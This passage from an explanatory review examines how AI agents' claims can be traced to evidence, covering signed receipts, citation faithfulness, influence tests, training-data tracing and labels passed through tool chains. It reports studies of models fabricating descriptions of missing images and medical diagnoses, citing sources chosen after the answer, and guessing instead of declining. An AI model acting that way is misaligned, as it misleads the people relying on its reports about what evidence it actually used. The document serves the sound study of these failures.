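The method assumes that the recorder is honest and accurate. It hashes the history after the agent has answered, so it can't detect an event that the recorder got wrong before then. It also uses no secret key, so it can't stop someone from replacing both the record and its hash. Hu and colleagues leave this problem to outside safeguards such as a signed log.

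### Integrity and support

A secure link can also point to the wrong record. If the school's agent mistook the copper result for the lead result and cited the copper row, the receipt would preserve that mistake. Hu and colleagues therefore check integrity separately from whether the record supports the claim.

In one test, researchers took 16 valid receipts and damaged each in nine ways, for example by changing a quotation or reordering events. The software rejected all 144 damaged receipts. The researchers then tried 16 misleading claims that shared many words with their sources, and the software accepted all of them.

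Those claims passed because the support test accepts a claim if the source contains its text or at least half of its distinct words. Suppose a source reads, "The kitchen tap had 12 µg/L of lead, and the library tap had none." The false claim "The library tap had 12 µg/L of lead" would pass because all its words appear in the source.

A larger test used 384 pairs of claims and source passages that human annotators had judged.

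| Test | Unsupported claims accepted | Supported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Valid receipt only | 94% | 99% |
| Shared words | 32% | 89% |
| AI judge | 12% | 89% |
| Shared words plus rules for conflicts | 7% | 85% |

A valid receipt was almost no evidence that the source supported a claim, because nearly all the unsupported claims had one too. The rules for conflicts helped most. They require every number, name and date in the claim to appear in the source, and reject a claim if it contains one word of an opposed pair and the source contains the other, such as "before" and "after".

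Even these rules would probably accept the false claim about the library tap, because its number and place both appear in the source. They could also reject a correct calculation. If a source gave lead levels of 12 and 3, a claim that the level fell by 9 would fail because the source contains no 9. These rules work better for claims that repeat a source than for claims inferred from it.

The evidence for a claim is harder to trace in long tasks. Wang and colleagues point out that evidence may pass through summaries, memory and other agents before it reaches a claim, so matching text is not enough to trace it. They consider it an open problem to trace individual claims reliably through long runs.

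### Quotation, compression and inference

Choosing a support test would be easier if the record showed how the evidence was meant to support the claim. Yu and colleagues' system, TRACER, has the agent use three relations to describe this support for every sentence, and record the tool call and the exact evidence.

| Relation | Meaning | In the school's case |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | The claim repeats what the tool returned, with little change | "Lead was 12", from the laboratory's row |
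| Compression | The claim shortens a longer result without adding any reasoning | "The laboratory found lead in the kitchen", from a full test report |
| Inference | The claim combines, compares or calculates from the evidence | "The supply pipe is probably lead", from the reading and the building's age |

A good record needs both these relations and the labels for kinds of claim, because the same relation can apply to different kinds. A quotation from the laboratory's database is an observed claim, one from the plumbing model's output is simulated, and one from a newsletter is reported.

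TRACER answers questions about images using seven tools, including text recognition, web search and a calculator. In training, a verifier checks whether each cited call happened, whether the evidence really came from it, and whether the stated relation holds. The reward for an answer is

R = A × T × (1 + 0.5C).

A is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. T is 1 if every link passes and 0 otherwise. C is the share of tool calls that the answer validly cites. A correct answer that validly cites three of its four tool calls scores 1.375 if every link passes and 0 if any link fails.

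On 2,550 test questions, TRACER answered 78.2% correctly, compared with 54.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro with tools. This comparison favors TRACER, because Yu and colleagues trained it on similar questions and the rival models date from 2024 and 2025. The same small model, trained to use tools but not to record links, scored 70.9%. Adding links to the training examples raised this to 73.6%, and reinforcement learning with the reward above raised it to 78.2%. The final version also made 30% fewer tool calls than the one trained without links.

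An AI judge passed all the links in 93.6% of TRACER's answers. That average may hide weaker performance on inferences, since about two-thirds of the links in the dataset are quotations and only 23% are inferences. In *GenProve*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the same relations in answers based on text documents and found that models were good at quotation but much worse at inference. Readers need the most help with inferences, because they can check a quotation by looking at the source.

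TRACER also has no way to label a guess. Its format requires at least one source for every sentence, so the school's agent would have to drop its remark about filters or attach a source that doesn't support it. The reward favours dropping it, which is often the right choice, but "no source found" would be a useful fourth option. A sound link shows that the evidence supports the sentence, but not that the model used that evidence to produce it.

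### LEDGER's map from claims to evidence

Links from single sentences to their supporting records don't help much when a conclusion rests on hours of work. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes software that turns an agent's session into a graph, so a reviewer can start at a conclusion and follow links back to the evidence.

The bottom layer of the graph contains the session's recorded events, which ordinary software copies in order. A separate AI model, the tracer, groups these events into steps and larger phases, such as inspecting data or checking results, and connects them with six kinds of links. "Uses" and "produces" connect actions to files, "checked_by" links a result to its test, and "supports" links evidence to a claim. "Frames" and "informs" show how earlier requirements and findings shaped later work.

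In one case study, an agent analysed air-quality data and reported the typical daily pattern. Its first script had crashed because an optional software package was missing. A reviewer could follow the graph from the final claim to the chart and tables, and from there to the failed script, the repair and the successful rerun.

In the other case study, an agent added a function to NetworkX, an established software library. Its first version passed its tests, and it later added protection against missing data, with a new test. In its final message, the agent reported one passing test run, but the graph showed which test covered which behaviour.

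Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the main weakness is in the tracer's groups and links. Unlike the copied events, which are fixed, these are interpretations that can be incomplete, unstable or wrong. A "supports" link, for example, is a claim inferred by an AI model. A reviewer who trusts a wrong link might stop looking sooner than one who had only the raw log, so the interface keeps the original events available.

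The evidence for LEDGER consists of these two case studies, which illustrate what a reviewer could see but don't measure whether reviewers find more errors or work faster. Kim and colleagues leave for future work whether the tracer would draw the same graph twice from the same session.

### One sentence from query to reader

None of these systems does everything needed to link a claim to its supporting record, but their methods could be combined. Here is how they might apply to the claim "Lead was 12 micrograms per litre on 3 March."

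1. **Capture.** The recorder saves the query and the row it returned as entry 7 of the log. The signature covers the whole entry, including the count and the facts. The entry also shows that the query covered only 1–5 March and that the tool left out no matching rows.
2. **Tagging.** The agent writes the sentence and tags it as a quotation from entry 7.
3. **Anchoring.** The software notes that the sentence occupies the first 44 characters of the answer. It hashes the sentence and its position together with the row, the database version and the log so far.
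4. **Integrity check.** Another program rebuilds the hash from the saved files. A match shows that the sentence appeared in this answer with a link to this row. If someone later changes the 12 to a 2, the hashes will no longer match.
5. **Support check.** The substance, number, unit and date all agree with the row. But the row describes the kitchen tap and the sentence names no tap, so a parent could take 12 as the level throughout the school. Hu and colleagues' rules would miss this, because they look for details in the claim that are missing from the source, and here the missing detail is in the claim. A person or a careful AI judge should notice it.
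6. **Labelling.** The database holds laboratory measurements, so the claim is observed.
7. **Correction.** The agent changes the sentence to "Lead at the kitchen tap was 12 micrograms per litre on 3 March." The software makes a new receipt, since the old one covers the old wording, and repeats the checks.

The school then sees the corrected sentence with the label "observed" and a link to entry 7.

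## Claims drawn from documents or from training alone

The school's lead reading came from a single database row, which makes it easy to check. Suppose a parent then asks about the pipe. The agent searches the web and the school's files and answers, with two citations, "The water company plans to replace the pipe by June." The citations don't guarantee that the documents give this date or that the agent got it from them, though most readers would assume both.

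### Four facts about a source

A record needs to show separately whether software retrieved a document for the model, whether the answer cites it, whether it supports the claim, and whether it influenced the answer. Roughly, a document influenced the answer if the answer would probably have been different without it.

| Case | Retrieved | Cited | Supports the claim | Influenced the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
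| The agent takes the date from the company's letter and cites it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The model would have written "June" anyway, and cites the letter | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The model picks up "June" from an article about another school | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| The agent cites a letter that doesn't exist | No | Yes | No | No |
| The signed contract says June, but the agent never searched for it | No | No | Yes | No |

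The log shows which documents the software retrieved, and the answer shows which documents it cites. To judge whether a document supports a claim, someone has to compare the two. Whether a document influenced the answer is the hardest to establish because it takes an experiment.

The citation is still useful in the second case because the letter supports the claim. Whether the letter influenced the agent also matters, because the agent might have written "June" even if the letter had read "September".

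### Removing or altering a document

The usual way to test a document's influence is to run the model again without the document and compare the answers. Suppose the agent has the company's letter, a school newsletter that repeats the date, and a history of the building. These are invented probabilities that it answers "June".

| Documents given to the model | Probability of "June" |
|---|---|
| All three | 95% |
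| All except the history | 95% |
| All except the letter | 95% |
| All except the newsletter | 95% |
| Only the history | 10% |

Removing the letter and the newsletter together lowers the probability by 85 percentage points, but removing any one of the three documents alone doesn't change it, because the letter and the newsletter can each make up for the other's absence. Measuring influence one document at a time would therefore wrongly suggest that the agent ignored its sources.

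Testing combinations solves this. With the letter, the probability is 95% whether or not the newsletter is there. Without the letter, it is 95% with the newsletter and 10% without, an average of 52.5%. The letter's average influence is therefore 42.5 percentage points, and so is the newsletter's. But ten documents have 1,024 combinations, so testing them all takes a lot of computation. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) describes ContextCite, which needs less computation because it tests only a random sample of combinations and fits a simple formula to the results.

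Another option is to change the document. If the letter's date is changed from June to August and the agent answers "August", the date came from the letter. This test leaves the rest of the input alone, whereas removing a whole document may change the answer by making the input shorter. If the newsletter still says June, an agent that keeps "June" and cites the newsletter may be responding sensibly to the conflict.

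### Citations added after the answer

Researchers had evidence by 2024 that models sometimes choose an answer first and look for a citation afterwards. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues called this post-rationalisation in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024). They counted a citation as faithful only if the model had retrieved the document and the document both supported the statement and helped cause it.

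They tested Command R+, a model that the company Cohere had trained to give cited answers.

1. The model answered real search questions from five Wikipedia passages and cited its sources.
2. The researchers took a short cited phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different passage.
3. They asked the question again and checked whether the model now cited the altered passage for that phrase.

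The bare phrase gave the model no new evidence, so citing it suggests the model was matching words. When the phrase reappeared in the answer, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time if that passage was random, 57% if the model had considered it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

According to the paper's summary, up to 57% of citations lacked faithfulness. But that figure is how often, in one condition, the model cited a passage where a phrase had been planted, and the rate for ordinary citations could be very different. The passage that originally supported the phrase was usually still in the input, so the model could have used it properly and then added a needless second citation.

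Later work made influence part of training and reporting. SelfCite, a 2025 method that Faizan and Alharthi cite, rewards a model for citing text that is both necessary and sufficient. Removing the cited text should make the statement less likely, and keeping only that text should leave it likely. The second condition helps when another source duplicates the cited text. In the school's case, removing the letter changes nothing, but the letter alone would be enough to make the model answer "June".

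### ProvenAI's four verdicts

Faizan and Alharthi designed ProvenAI to report correctness, citations and influence separately. It uses HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from more than one document. ProvenAI retrieves ten passages, and a small language model writes an answer with at most two citations. An audit program compares the cited titles with the correct sources listed in HotpotQA. To measure influence, ProvenAI removes one passage at a time and generates a new answer.

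The influence score is

φ = 0.8Δa + 0.2Δc.

Δa measures how much the answer's wording changes. It is 1 minus the fraction of distinct words across the two answers that appear in both. Δc measures the change in the lists of citations the same way. The software compares φ with a threshold and gives each passage one of four verdicts.

| | Influence at or above the threshold | Influence below the threshold |
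|---|---|---|
| Cited | Used | Hallucinated citation |
| Not cited | Uncited influential | Low influence |

"Hallucinated citation" is a misleading name, since the passage exists, the software retrieved it, and it may fully support the claim.

The model answered 53.53% of 7,405 questions correctly and had an average citation score of 71.55%. The citation score combines the share of cited titles that were right with the share of right titles that it cited. This score shows that the model often named the right documents even when its answer was marked wrong. But the audit didn't measure whether the passages supported what the model wrote.

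Faizan and Alharthi switched the influence test off for this run because it needs about 11 answers per question. Their evidence on influence is one worked example, a question about whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly answered yes and cited the two right documents. ProvenAI labelled one "used" and the other a "hallucinated citation", and flagged seven uncited passages as influential.

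The example is weaker than it looks. The average influence score was 0.97 out of 1, so even the lowest of the ten scores must have been at least about 0.65. The "hallucinated" citation therefore scored high and missed the threshold only because the threshold depends on the median score for that question.

Scores this high may mostly reflect rewording. Suppose the original answer is "The pipe will be replaced by June" and the citations stay the same. Changing "June" to "July" gives φ = 0.2, but rewriting the sentence as "Replacement is due by June", which keeps the date, gives φ = 0.64.

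The score can also miss real influence. Removing a document might lower the probability of "June" from 90% to 60% and raise that of "July" from 10% to 40%. The model would still write "June" if it always chose the likeliest word, so Δa would be 0. Faizan and Alharthi would prefer a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities directly:

D = Σ p ln(p/q),

where p and q are the probabilities of each possible next token with and without the document. Here D is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. (Their paper gives 0.092 for the same probabilities, apparently an arithmetic slip.) Their software couldn't read the model's probabilities, and many companies' hosted models don't reveal them in full either.

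### Audits of deep-research reports

Deep-research agents search many sources and write long reports with citations. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) cites the DeepTRACE audit, which found citation accuracy of 40% to 80% across systems. Incorrect citations are harder to spot than the invented references in official reports, because the source is often real and on the right topic. ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, planned correct syntheses but credited the reaction conditions to papers that had used different catalysts or starting materials.

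Rasheed and colleagues blame the way agents search. Many search tools turn each text into a list of numbers and look for texts with similar lists. A paper showing that a treatment works and one showing that it fails share most of their vocabulary, so a search for the claim that it works will probably return both. Rasheed and colleagues think larger models can't fix this. That seems too strong, because the search only chooses what the model reads, and a good model can notice that a paper contradicts the claim.

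They propose four measures for checking reports claim by claim. The last column applies them to an invented report with 20 claims.

| Measure | Definition | Invented report |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Claims with a complete path back to sources, divided by all claims | 15 of 20, or 0.75 |
| Provenance soundness | Citations whose source supports the claim strongly enough, divided by all citations | 18 of 30, or 0.60 |
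| Contradiction transparency | Conflicts between sources that the report mentions, divided by all such conflicts | 1 of 4, or 0.25 |
| Audit effort | Average minutes an expert needs to check a claim, given its path and sources | 6 minutes |

The measures work best together. An agent could raise its coverage but lower its soundness by attaching a weak source to every claim, or get perfect soundness with poor coverage by citing one safe fact. Contradiction transparency is harder to calculate because somebody has to find all the conflicts, including those missing from the report.

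None of the four measures tests whether a source influenced the claim. The path from source to claim includes reasoning steps that the agent writes, and it can write them to fit an answer it has already chosen, much as it can make up reasons in a log. Rasheed and colleagues illustrate the measures with a hypothetical comparison in which coverage rises from 0.33 to 1, and have yet to show how real agents score.

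They also define a report as auditable if checking it takes much less effort than producing it. This standard is odd when an agent can write a report in minutes, because a person would then have to check it in seconds. It would make more sense to compare the effort of checking with the effort of doing the research by hand.

### Tracing a claim to training data

The agent retrieved no source for its remark that most families already use filters. Something in the model's training made the remark likely, and researchers have two main ways of looking for it.

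The simpler way to connect an answer to training data is to search the data for the same words. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, does this for the institute's OLMo models. It highlights stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them. This is possible because the institute publishes its training data, which most leading AI companies don't.

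A match gives the reader a document to examine. If a page contains "most families already use filters", the reader can look for the survey behind it. But the match doesn't show that the model's sentence came from that page. Thousands of other pages may contain similar wording, and a model can produce a phrase by combining patterns from pages that don't contain it. A search with no matches doesn't rule out a source in the training data, because the model may have learned the idea from a page that worded it differently.

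A match also does not show that the claim is true. The page could be an advertisement for filters or a survey from another country, and neither would be good evidence about families at this school.

The other way is to estimate influence. The ideal test would train the model again without the document, but that is far too expensive to do for every claim. Influence functions approximate the result from the finished model:

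influence of document d on claim c ≈ g(c) · H⁻¹g(d).

Here g(c) is the direction in which a small change to the model's weights, its internal numbers, would most increase the log-probability of the claim, and g(d) is the corresponding direction for the document. H describes the curvature of the training error as the weights change. A large positive result suggests that learning from the document made the claim more likely.

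For a large model, H is too big to calculate exactly, so the software must approximate it too. A high score is therefore some evidence of cause, but weaker evidence than retraining the model would give. Duplicates are a problem again here. If 10,000 pages repeat a fact, removing any one would hardly matter, so each could get a tiny score even though together they taught the model the fact. A false page can also be very influential.

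### Answers about images that never arrived

Sometimes a model describes evidence it never received. A parent might ask the school's agent whether a photograph shows a lead pipe, but the upload might fail. If the agent answers, "Yes, the photo shows a dull grey pipe", the parent can't tell from the answer that the agent never received the photo.

*Mirage Probes* (2026) identifies this behaviour by comparing a model's answers with and without the image, because the answer alone isn't enough to detect it. This is the influence test applied to an image instead of a document.

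OpenAI ran a version of the test on CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, after removing all the charts. According to *Introducing GPT-5*, OpenAI's model o3 still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes training that may explain the difference. OpenAI gave GPT-5 tasks with missing content or broken tools and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them.

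The improvement didn't last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published four months later, reports these rates.

| Prompts with the chart missing | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rules about the form of the answer | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Lenient rules | 34.1% | 54.0% |

OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 was partly obeying instructions such as "Only output an integer", which leave no room to mention a missing chart. This can't fully explain the increase, because the rate also rose when the output rules were lenient. Between the same two models, the estimated share of deceptive responses in ordinary use fell from 7.7% to 1.6%, so a model can evidently become more honest overall while getting worse at noticing a missing image.

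OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimates deception on prompts that represent ordinary use. It also reports that GPT-5.4 asks for missing information on health questions much less than GPT-5.2.

Other companies' models have the same problem. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 with questions about images that were missing, across 20 fields. On average, the models confidently described the missing images over 60% of the time. With extra instructions of the kind researchers often use in tests, most models did so 90–100% of the time. These rates aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's, because the questions and scoring differed.

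Invented details could do harm. When Asadi and colleagues repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose nonexistent medical images, it named diseases, including some that would need urgent treatment, far more often than it reported a normal result. *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026) reports a lower rate from a Carnegie Mellon study, in which Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini made up diagnoses in 18% of cases with missing images, using assumptions based on patients' demographics.

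A model can answer a question about an image correctly without using the image. Across six benchmarks, four leading models kept an average of 70–80% of their usual accuracy when the images were removed. Some of that is luck, since a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. But Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. It learned to use clues in the questions and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average without seeing any X-rays.

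Asking a model to guess is a poor way to measure how much such clues help. GPT-5.1 scored lower when it was told the image was missing and asked to guess than when the prompt implied that an image was there.

If the harness records which files it passed to the model, the log will show that no photograph arrived, which the answer alone can't show. That is enough to reject "the photo shows a lead pipe" as false, although the pipe may still be lead. The failed upload should have its own log entry, because a missing image entry could also mean that nobody was recording images.

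### What "merely plausible" means in a record

A claim with no support in the record may be a guess, or the model may have learned it from a good textbook that no record lists.

OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, show how much the odds can vary. The models had no web access, so every answer came from training alone and would count as merely plausible. The last column is calculated from OpenAI's figures.

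| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 58% |
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |

The two smaller models got about the same number right, but o4-mini gave nearly three times as many wrong answers because it almost never declined to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that tests that count only correct answers reward this kind of guessing. Readers of a report have much more reason to worry about a claim labelled "merely plausible" when it comes from a model that always answers.

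The record should also state where somebody looked for support, so the school knows what to try next. For the remark about filters, it could read, "This run's log and the three retrieved documents contain no support for this remark. Nobody searched for a survey."

If the school then finds a survey showing that 70% of its families use filters, the survey can support the claim, and the label can change to "reported". A source can be added later as long as the record includes the date and a note that the agent never saw the survey. Without that note, the next reader would think the agent had based its answer on the survey.

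## Carrying labels through chains of tools and agents

An agent can turn a guess into an apparent observation by passing it through a tool. Suppose the school's agent guesses the supply pipe is lead and calls a tool named plumbing_expert. The tool sends the question to a second language model, which replies, "The supply pipe is lead." The harness adds this reply to the agent's input in the same format as the laboratory's row containing the 12, and the agent lists the lead pipe as a finding in its report.

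The claim would pass most checks on its link to the record, because the call took place, the log holds the reply word for word, and the report quotes it accurately. Basu's scheme would class the sentence as perception because a tool returned it, even though nobody has looked at the pipe.

### Semantic laundering

*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) defines a claim's warrant as a pair, ⟨O, I⟩, where O is the set of observations behind the claim and I is the set of inference rules that lead from them to it. A step strengthens the warrant only if it adds new observations or new validated rules, such as a mathematical derivation or a verified algorithm. In semantic laundering, a weakly warranted claim crosses a boundary, such as a tool call, and the software then treats it as strongly warranted although no such step took place.

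The school's agent had the same reading and building date before and after it called plumbing_expert, so the call added nothing to O or I. Laundering concerns the status the software gives a claim, so the claim may still be true.

Romanchuk and Bondar's remedy is to give every tool one of three classes.

| Class | What the tool returns | Can the result count as an observation? | In the school's case |
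|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | The state of the outside world | Yes | The query to the laboratory's database |
| Computation | A fixed transformation of existing observations, such as sorting or filtering | Yes | A program that sorts the readings by date |
| Generator | New propositions, such as a language model's output | No | plumbing_expert |

The plumbing simulation fits none of these classes well. It predicts a lead level that nobody has measured, so it does more than transform existing observations, but it isn't a language model either. If a developer classified it as computation, its predicted 3 would be labeled as an observation, so simulations need their own class.

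### The self-licensing theorem

Romanchuk and Bondar argue that common agent software makes circular justification inevitable. Their theorem has three assumptions.

1. The software treats the agent's statements and its tools' outputs as interchangeable propositions of one type.
2. It accepts every tool result as an observation, whatever the tool's class.
3. It gives each proposition a status, such as "assert" or "refuse", and text from a language model can influence that status.

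The proof follows a claim through the system.

1. The agent's model generates a claim, p₁: "The supply pipe is lead."
2. A tool passes p₁ to a second model, which returns p₂: "Yes, a building of this age would have a lead pipe."
3. By assumption 2, p₂ counts as an observation.
4. By assumption 3, p₂ helps to set the status of p₁.
5. By assumption 1, p₁ and p₂ are the same type of proposition, and the same kind of process generated both. The agent's guess has therefore gained its status from another guess.

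Romanchuk and Bondar acknowledge that the conclusion depends on treating all tool outputs alike. If the software labels p₂ as generator output and keeps it out of the observations, step 3 fails. The theorem therefore describes a design fault that developers can fix, rather than a limit on what agents in general can do.

"Inevitable" is also too strong. The proof depends on a tool that contains a language model, so an agent whose only tool is the laboratory's database could satisfy all three assumptions without reaching step 2. It is unclear how common the fault is. Romanchuk and Bondar name LangChain and other frameworks that don't distinguish the classes, but they demonstrate the fault with short sample programs of their own.

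### Whether a better model can help

Romanchuk and Bondar also claim that replacing the second model with a better one cannot help, because even an ideal language model produces propositions, not observations. They are right about the label, since even an excellent guess about the pipe is not an inspection. But they go further and hold that a claim's status does not depend at all on the quality of whatever generated it.

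Reliabilist philosophers would dispute this, because they hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Suppose somebody tests plumbing_expert on 200 buildings where plumbers have exposed the pipe, and half the pipes are lead. The tool answers "lead" for 90 of the 100 lead pipes and 20 of the 100 others. If the school starts with even odds that its pipe is lead, the answer "lead" raises the probability to 90/110, or 82%. A better model that answers "lead" for 99 of the lead pipes and 2 of the others would raise it to 98%.

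I think the reliabilists are right that a measured record of accuracy should count for a language model, as it does for a thermometer. The test results are observations, so once they are recorded, "the pipe is lead" becomes a claim inferred from the model's answer and its test results.

This only works if the tested buildings resemble the school. The answer must also add something to what the agent already knew. If the even odds already reflected the building's age, and the second model uses only age, its agreement adds very little.

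### A rule for passing labels on

Classifying whole tools is too coarse, because the same tool can return both observations and guesses. Suppose another agent guessed last month that the school has a lead pipe and saved the guess in a shared database. Romanchuk and Bondar give database queries as an example of an observer tool, so a later query would return the guess as an observation. They insist that warrant should come from a claim's content and not from the channel that delivered it, but classifying claims by tool bases warrant on the channel.

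Each stored item therefore needs its own labels. When software makes a new item from old ones, it can apply this rule:

labels(result) = labels(input 1) ∪ … ∪ labels(input n) ∪ {label of the operation}.

The symbol ∪ means combining the sets, so the result has the labels of all its inputs, plus one for the operation that produced it.

| Claim | Inputs | Operation | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead at the kitchen tap was 12 | The laboratory's row | Query | Observed |
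| The school dates from 1931 | The school's website | Retrieval | Reported |
| Buildings of that age usually have lead pipes | None on record | Text from the model | Merely plausible |
| The supply pipe is probably lead | The three claims above | Inference | Observed, reported, merely plausible, inferred |
| Replacing the pipe would bring the level to 3 | The reading, the claim about the pipe and a plumbing model | Simulation | All of the above, plus simulated |

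The last claim is still simulated, and its other labels show what it was built on. A reader can see that the predicted 3 depends at some step on a guess about old buildings. If the agent later finds a source for that guess, the software can relabel the guess and recalculate the two rows below it.

Security researchers use similar rules to stop agents from acting on untrusted text. In *SPA* (2026), a tool's result takes the labels of its inputs plus the tool's own label, while the output of a language model without tools takes only the labels of its inputs and of the conditions under which it ran. These rules stop a model from turning untrusted text into trusted text. For provenance, the model's step must also add a label, because a model given only laboratory readings could add a guess, which would otherwise be labelled "observed".

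*Agent libOS* (2026) describes software that never drops an input's label merely because the model seems not to have used that input. This is safe, but after a long task nearly every claim will carry nearly every label.

*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that a strict version of such a rule can make an agent almost useless. Each agent received a stored claim, such as where a user lives, and a task that depended on it. In half of the cases the user had stated the claim, and in the other half it came from a source that did not authorise the action, such as a third party's report. Without source labels, agents acted in 49.4% of the authorised cases and 50.3% of the unauthorised ones, so they could not tell the two apart. When every stored claim took the strictest label of any source in the conversation, both figures fell to 5.1%.

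### Which inputs a claim needs

A set of labels shows what went into a claim, but not whether the claim would still hold without one of its inputs. Database researchers have a more precise method called why-provenance, which Buneman, Khanna and Tan introduced in *Why and Where* (2001). *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) defines a witness as a set of input records that is enough to produce a given result. Why-provenance lists a result's witnesses separately, while lineage is a single list of all the records that contributed to the result.

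Suppose the school's agent claims that the supply pipe adds lead to the water, and the record holds three items:

- **a:** a laboratory reading of 1 microgram per litre where water enters the pipe;
- **b:** a laboratory reading of 11 where water leaves it;
- **c:** a simulation that attributes most of the lead at the taps to the pipe.

The claim follows from a and b together, or from c alone. Its lineage is {a, b, c}, and its why-provenance is {{a, b}, {c}}. As a formula, the support is

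ab + c,

where multiplication joins inputs that the claim needs together and addition separates alternatives. To find out what happens without the simulation, set c to 0. This leaves ab, so the claim survives. If the laboratory withdraws reading b, setting b to 0 leaves only c, and the claim then depends entirely on the simulation.

Any inputs that items share must be written out. If the simulation used reading b, then c should be written as bs, where s is the plumbing model. The support becomes ab + bs, and withdrawing b removes all of it. The same method shows when support is repeated. If a newsletter and a database entry both come from one guess, g, their combined support is g + g, or 2g, and setting g to 0 removes both.

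Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, worked out the general theory using commutative semirings. A commutative semiring is a set with addition and multiplication that follow most of the usual rules of arithmetic, including a(b + c) = ab + ac and 0 × a = 0, but it doesn't need subtraction or division. In their example, two query results have the same lineage, {r, s}, but different formulas, 2r² + rs and 2s² + rs. If r turns out to be unreliable, the first result loses all its support and the second keeps 2s², a difference that the lineage alone could not show.

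Software can store the formula once and use it for several questions, as Tannen (2017), in *The Semiring Framework for Database Provenance*, explains.

| Question | Multiplication means | Addition means | Answer for ab + c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the claim survive without simulations? | And | Or | Yes |
| How strong is the best line of support? | Multiply | Take the larger | 0.90, if confidence is 0.95 in each reading and 0.6 in the simulation |
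| How many derivations are there? | Multiply | Add | 2 |

The 0.90 is the product 0.95 × 0.95, not the probability that the claim is true. Multiplying assumes that errors in the two readings are independent, but a laboratory that mislabelled one bottle may well have mislabelled both. The formula also assumes that a and b justify the claim.

Claims of absence are harder to handle. In the formulas above, removing a record can only weaken support, but deleting a reading of 15 would make "no reading is higher than 12" true. According to *Data Flow Control* (2026), researchers still have no generally accepted formula for operations such as taking the difference between two tables. *A DBMS-independent approach for capturing provenance polynomials through query rewriting* (2025) notes that basic formulas also leave out calculations such as averages, but Tannen lists an extension that covers them.

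### Where free text defeats exact tracking

A database can work out these formulas because it can track which rows each operation combined. A language model's output doesn't include a record of which inputs it used. If the agent receives both readings and the simulation in one prompt and writes "The pipe adds lead", the support it used could be ab + c (both readings together, or the simulation alone), c (only the simulation) or abc (all three together). The sentence would be the same in each case, but without the simulation it would still have support only in the first.

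Matching words can't always show whether an input influenced an output. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) distinguishes explicit influence, where parts of an input reappear in the output, from implicit influence, where an input affects what the agent decides to produce but none of its content appears in the output. For example, a parent's complaint could lead the agent to investigate the pipe but never appear in its report.

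*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls label tracking through language models an open problem. It concludes that, for now, software can only assume that the output carries the labels of everything in the input. It suggests replacing these labels with graded ones that estimate how much information the output carries about each input. In the terms of the survey by Wang and colleagues, such estimates would count as inferred links, since the harness doesn't record them directly.

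A more practical method avoids tracking by changing the model's input. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes work by Siddiqui and colleagues, whose software estimates which inputs influenced an answer and then generates a new answer from those inputs alone. If the school's agent receives only the two readings and still concludes that the pipe adds lead, the new answer doesn't need the simulation's label, because the simulation wasn't in the prompt. Unlike in an ordinary influence test, the school would replace the old answer with the new one.

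What the model learned in training is still an input to every answer. If w stands for the model, the support for its two possible arguments is abw + cw, and setting w to 0 removes all of it. Ordinary software can sometimes add support that doesn't depend on w. A short program can check that 11 is greater than 1, which adds the term ab. Software can also compare "Lead was 12" with the laboratory's row and label the sentence "observed", however the model came to write it. It can't do the same for a paragraph that weighs ten documents against each other.

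### Labels lost in summaries, memory and handoffs

Long tasks require agents to shorten what they pass on, and qualifications are easy to cut. The school's agent might write, "The supply pipe is probably lead, judging by the building's age." A summary could shorten this to "likely lead supply pipe", and a memory entry to "lead supply pipe". The next agent would have no sign that "lead" was a guess. *LProp* (2026) describes how agents treat tentative judgements as reliable premises in later steps and miss the chance to check them.

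In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in 36 invented scenarios where one agent summarised a conversation for another. They scored how well facts and qualifying phrases survived, from 0 for absent to 1 for fully preserved.

| Model | Qualifying phrases, ordinary handoff | Qualifying phrases, 25-word limit | Facts, 25-word limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.954 | 0.690 | 0.997 |
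| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.880 | 0.580 | 0.972 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.915 | 0.557 | 0.977 |

Under the 25-word limit, the summaries dropped between 25% and 39% of the phrases entirely. Losses also built up over three handoffs when each agent recalled only part of its memory. Between the first and third handoffs, the score fell by a further 0.38 for GPT-5-mini and 0.28 for DeepSeek. This evidence is somewhat indirect, because only one of the four types of phrase, which included "not confirmed", expressed doubt. The others covered who owned the information and who could see it.

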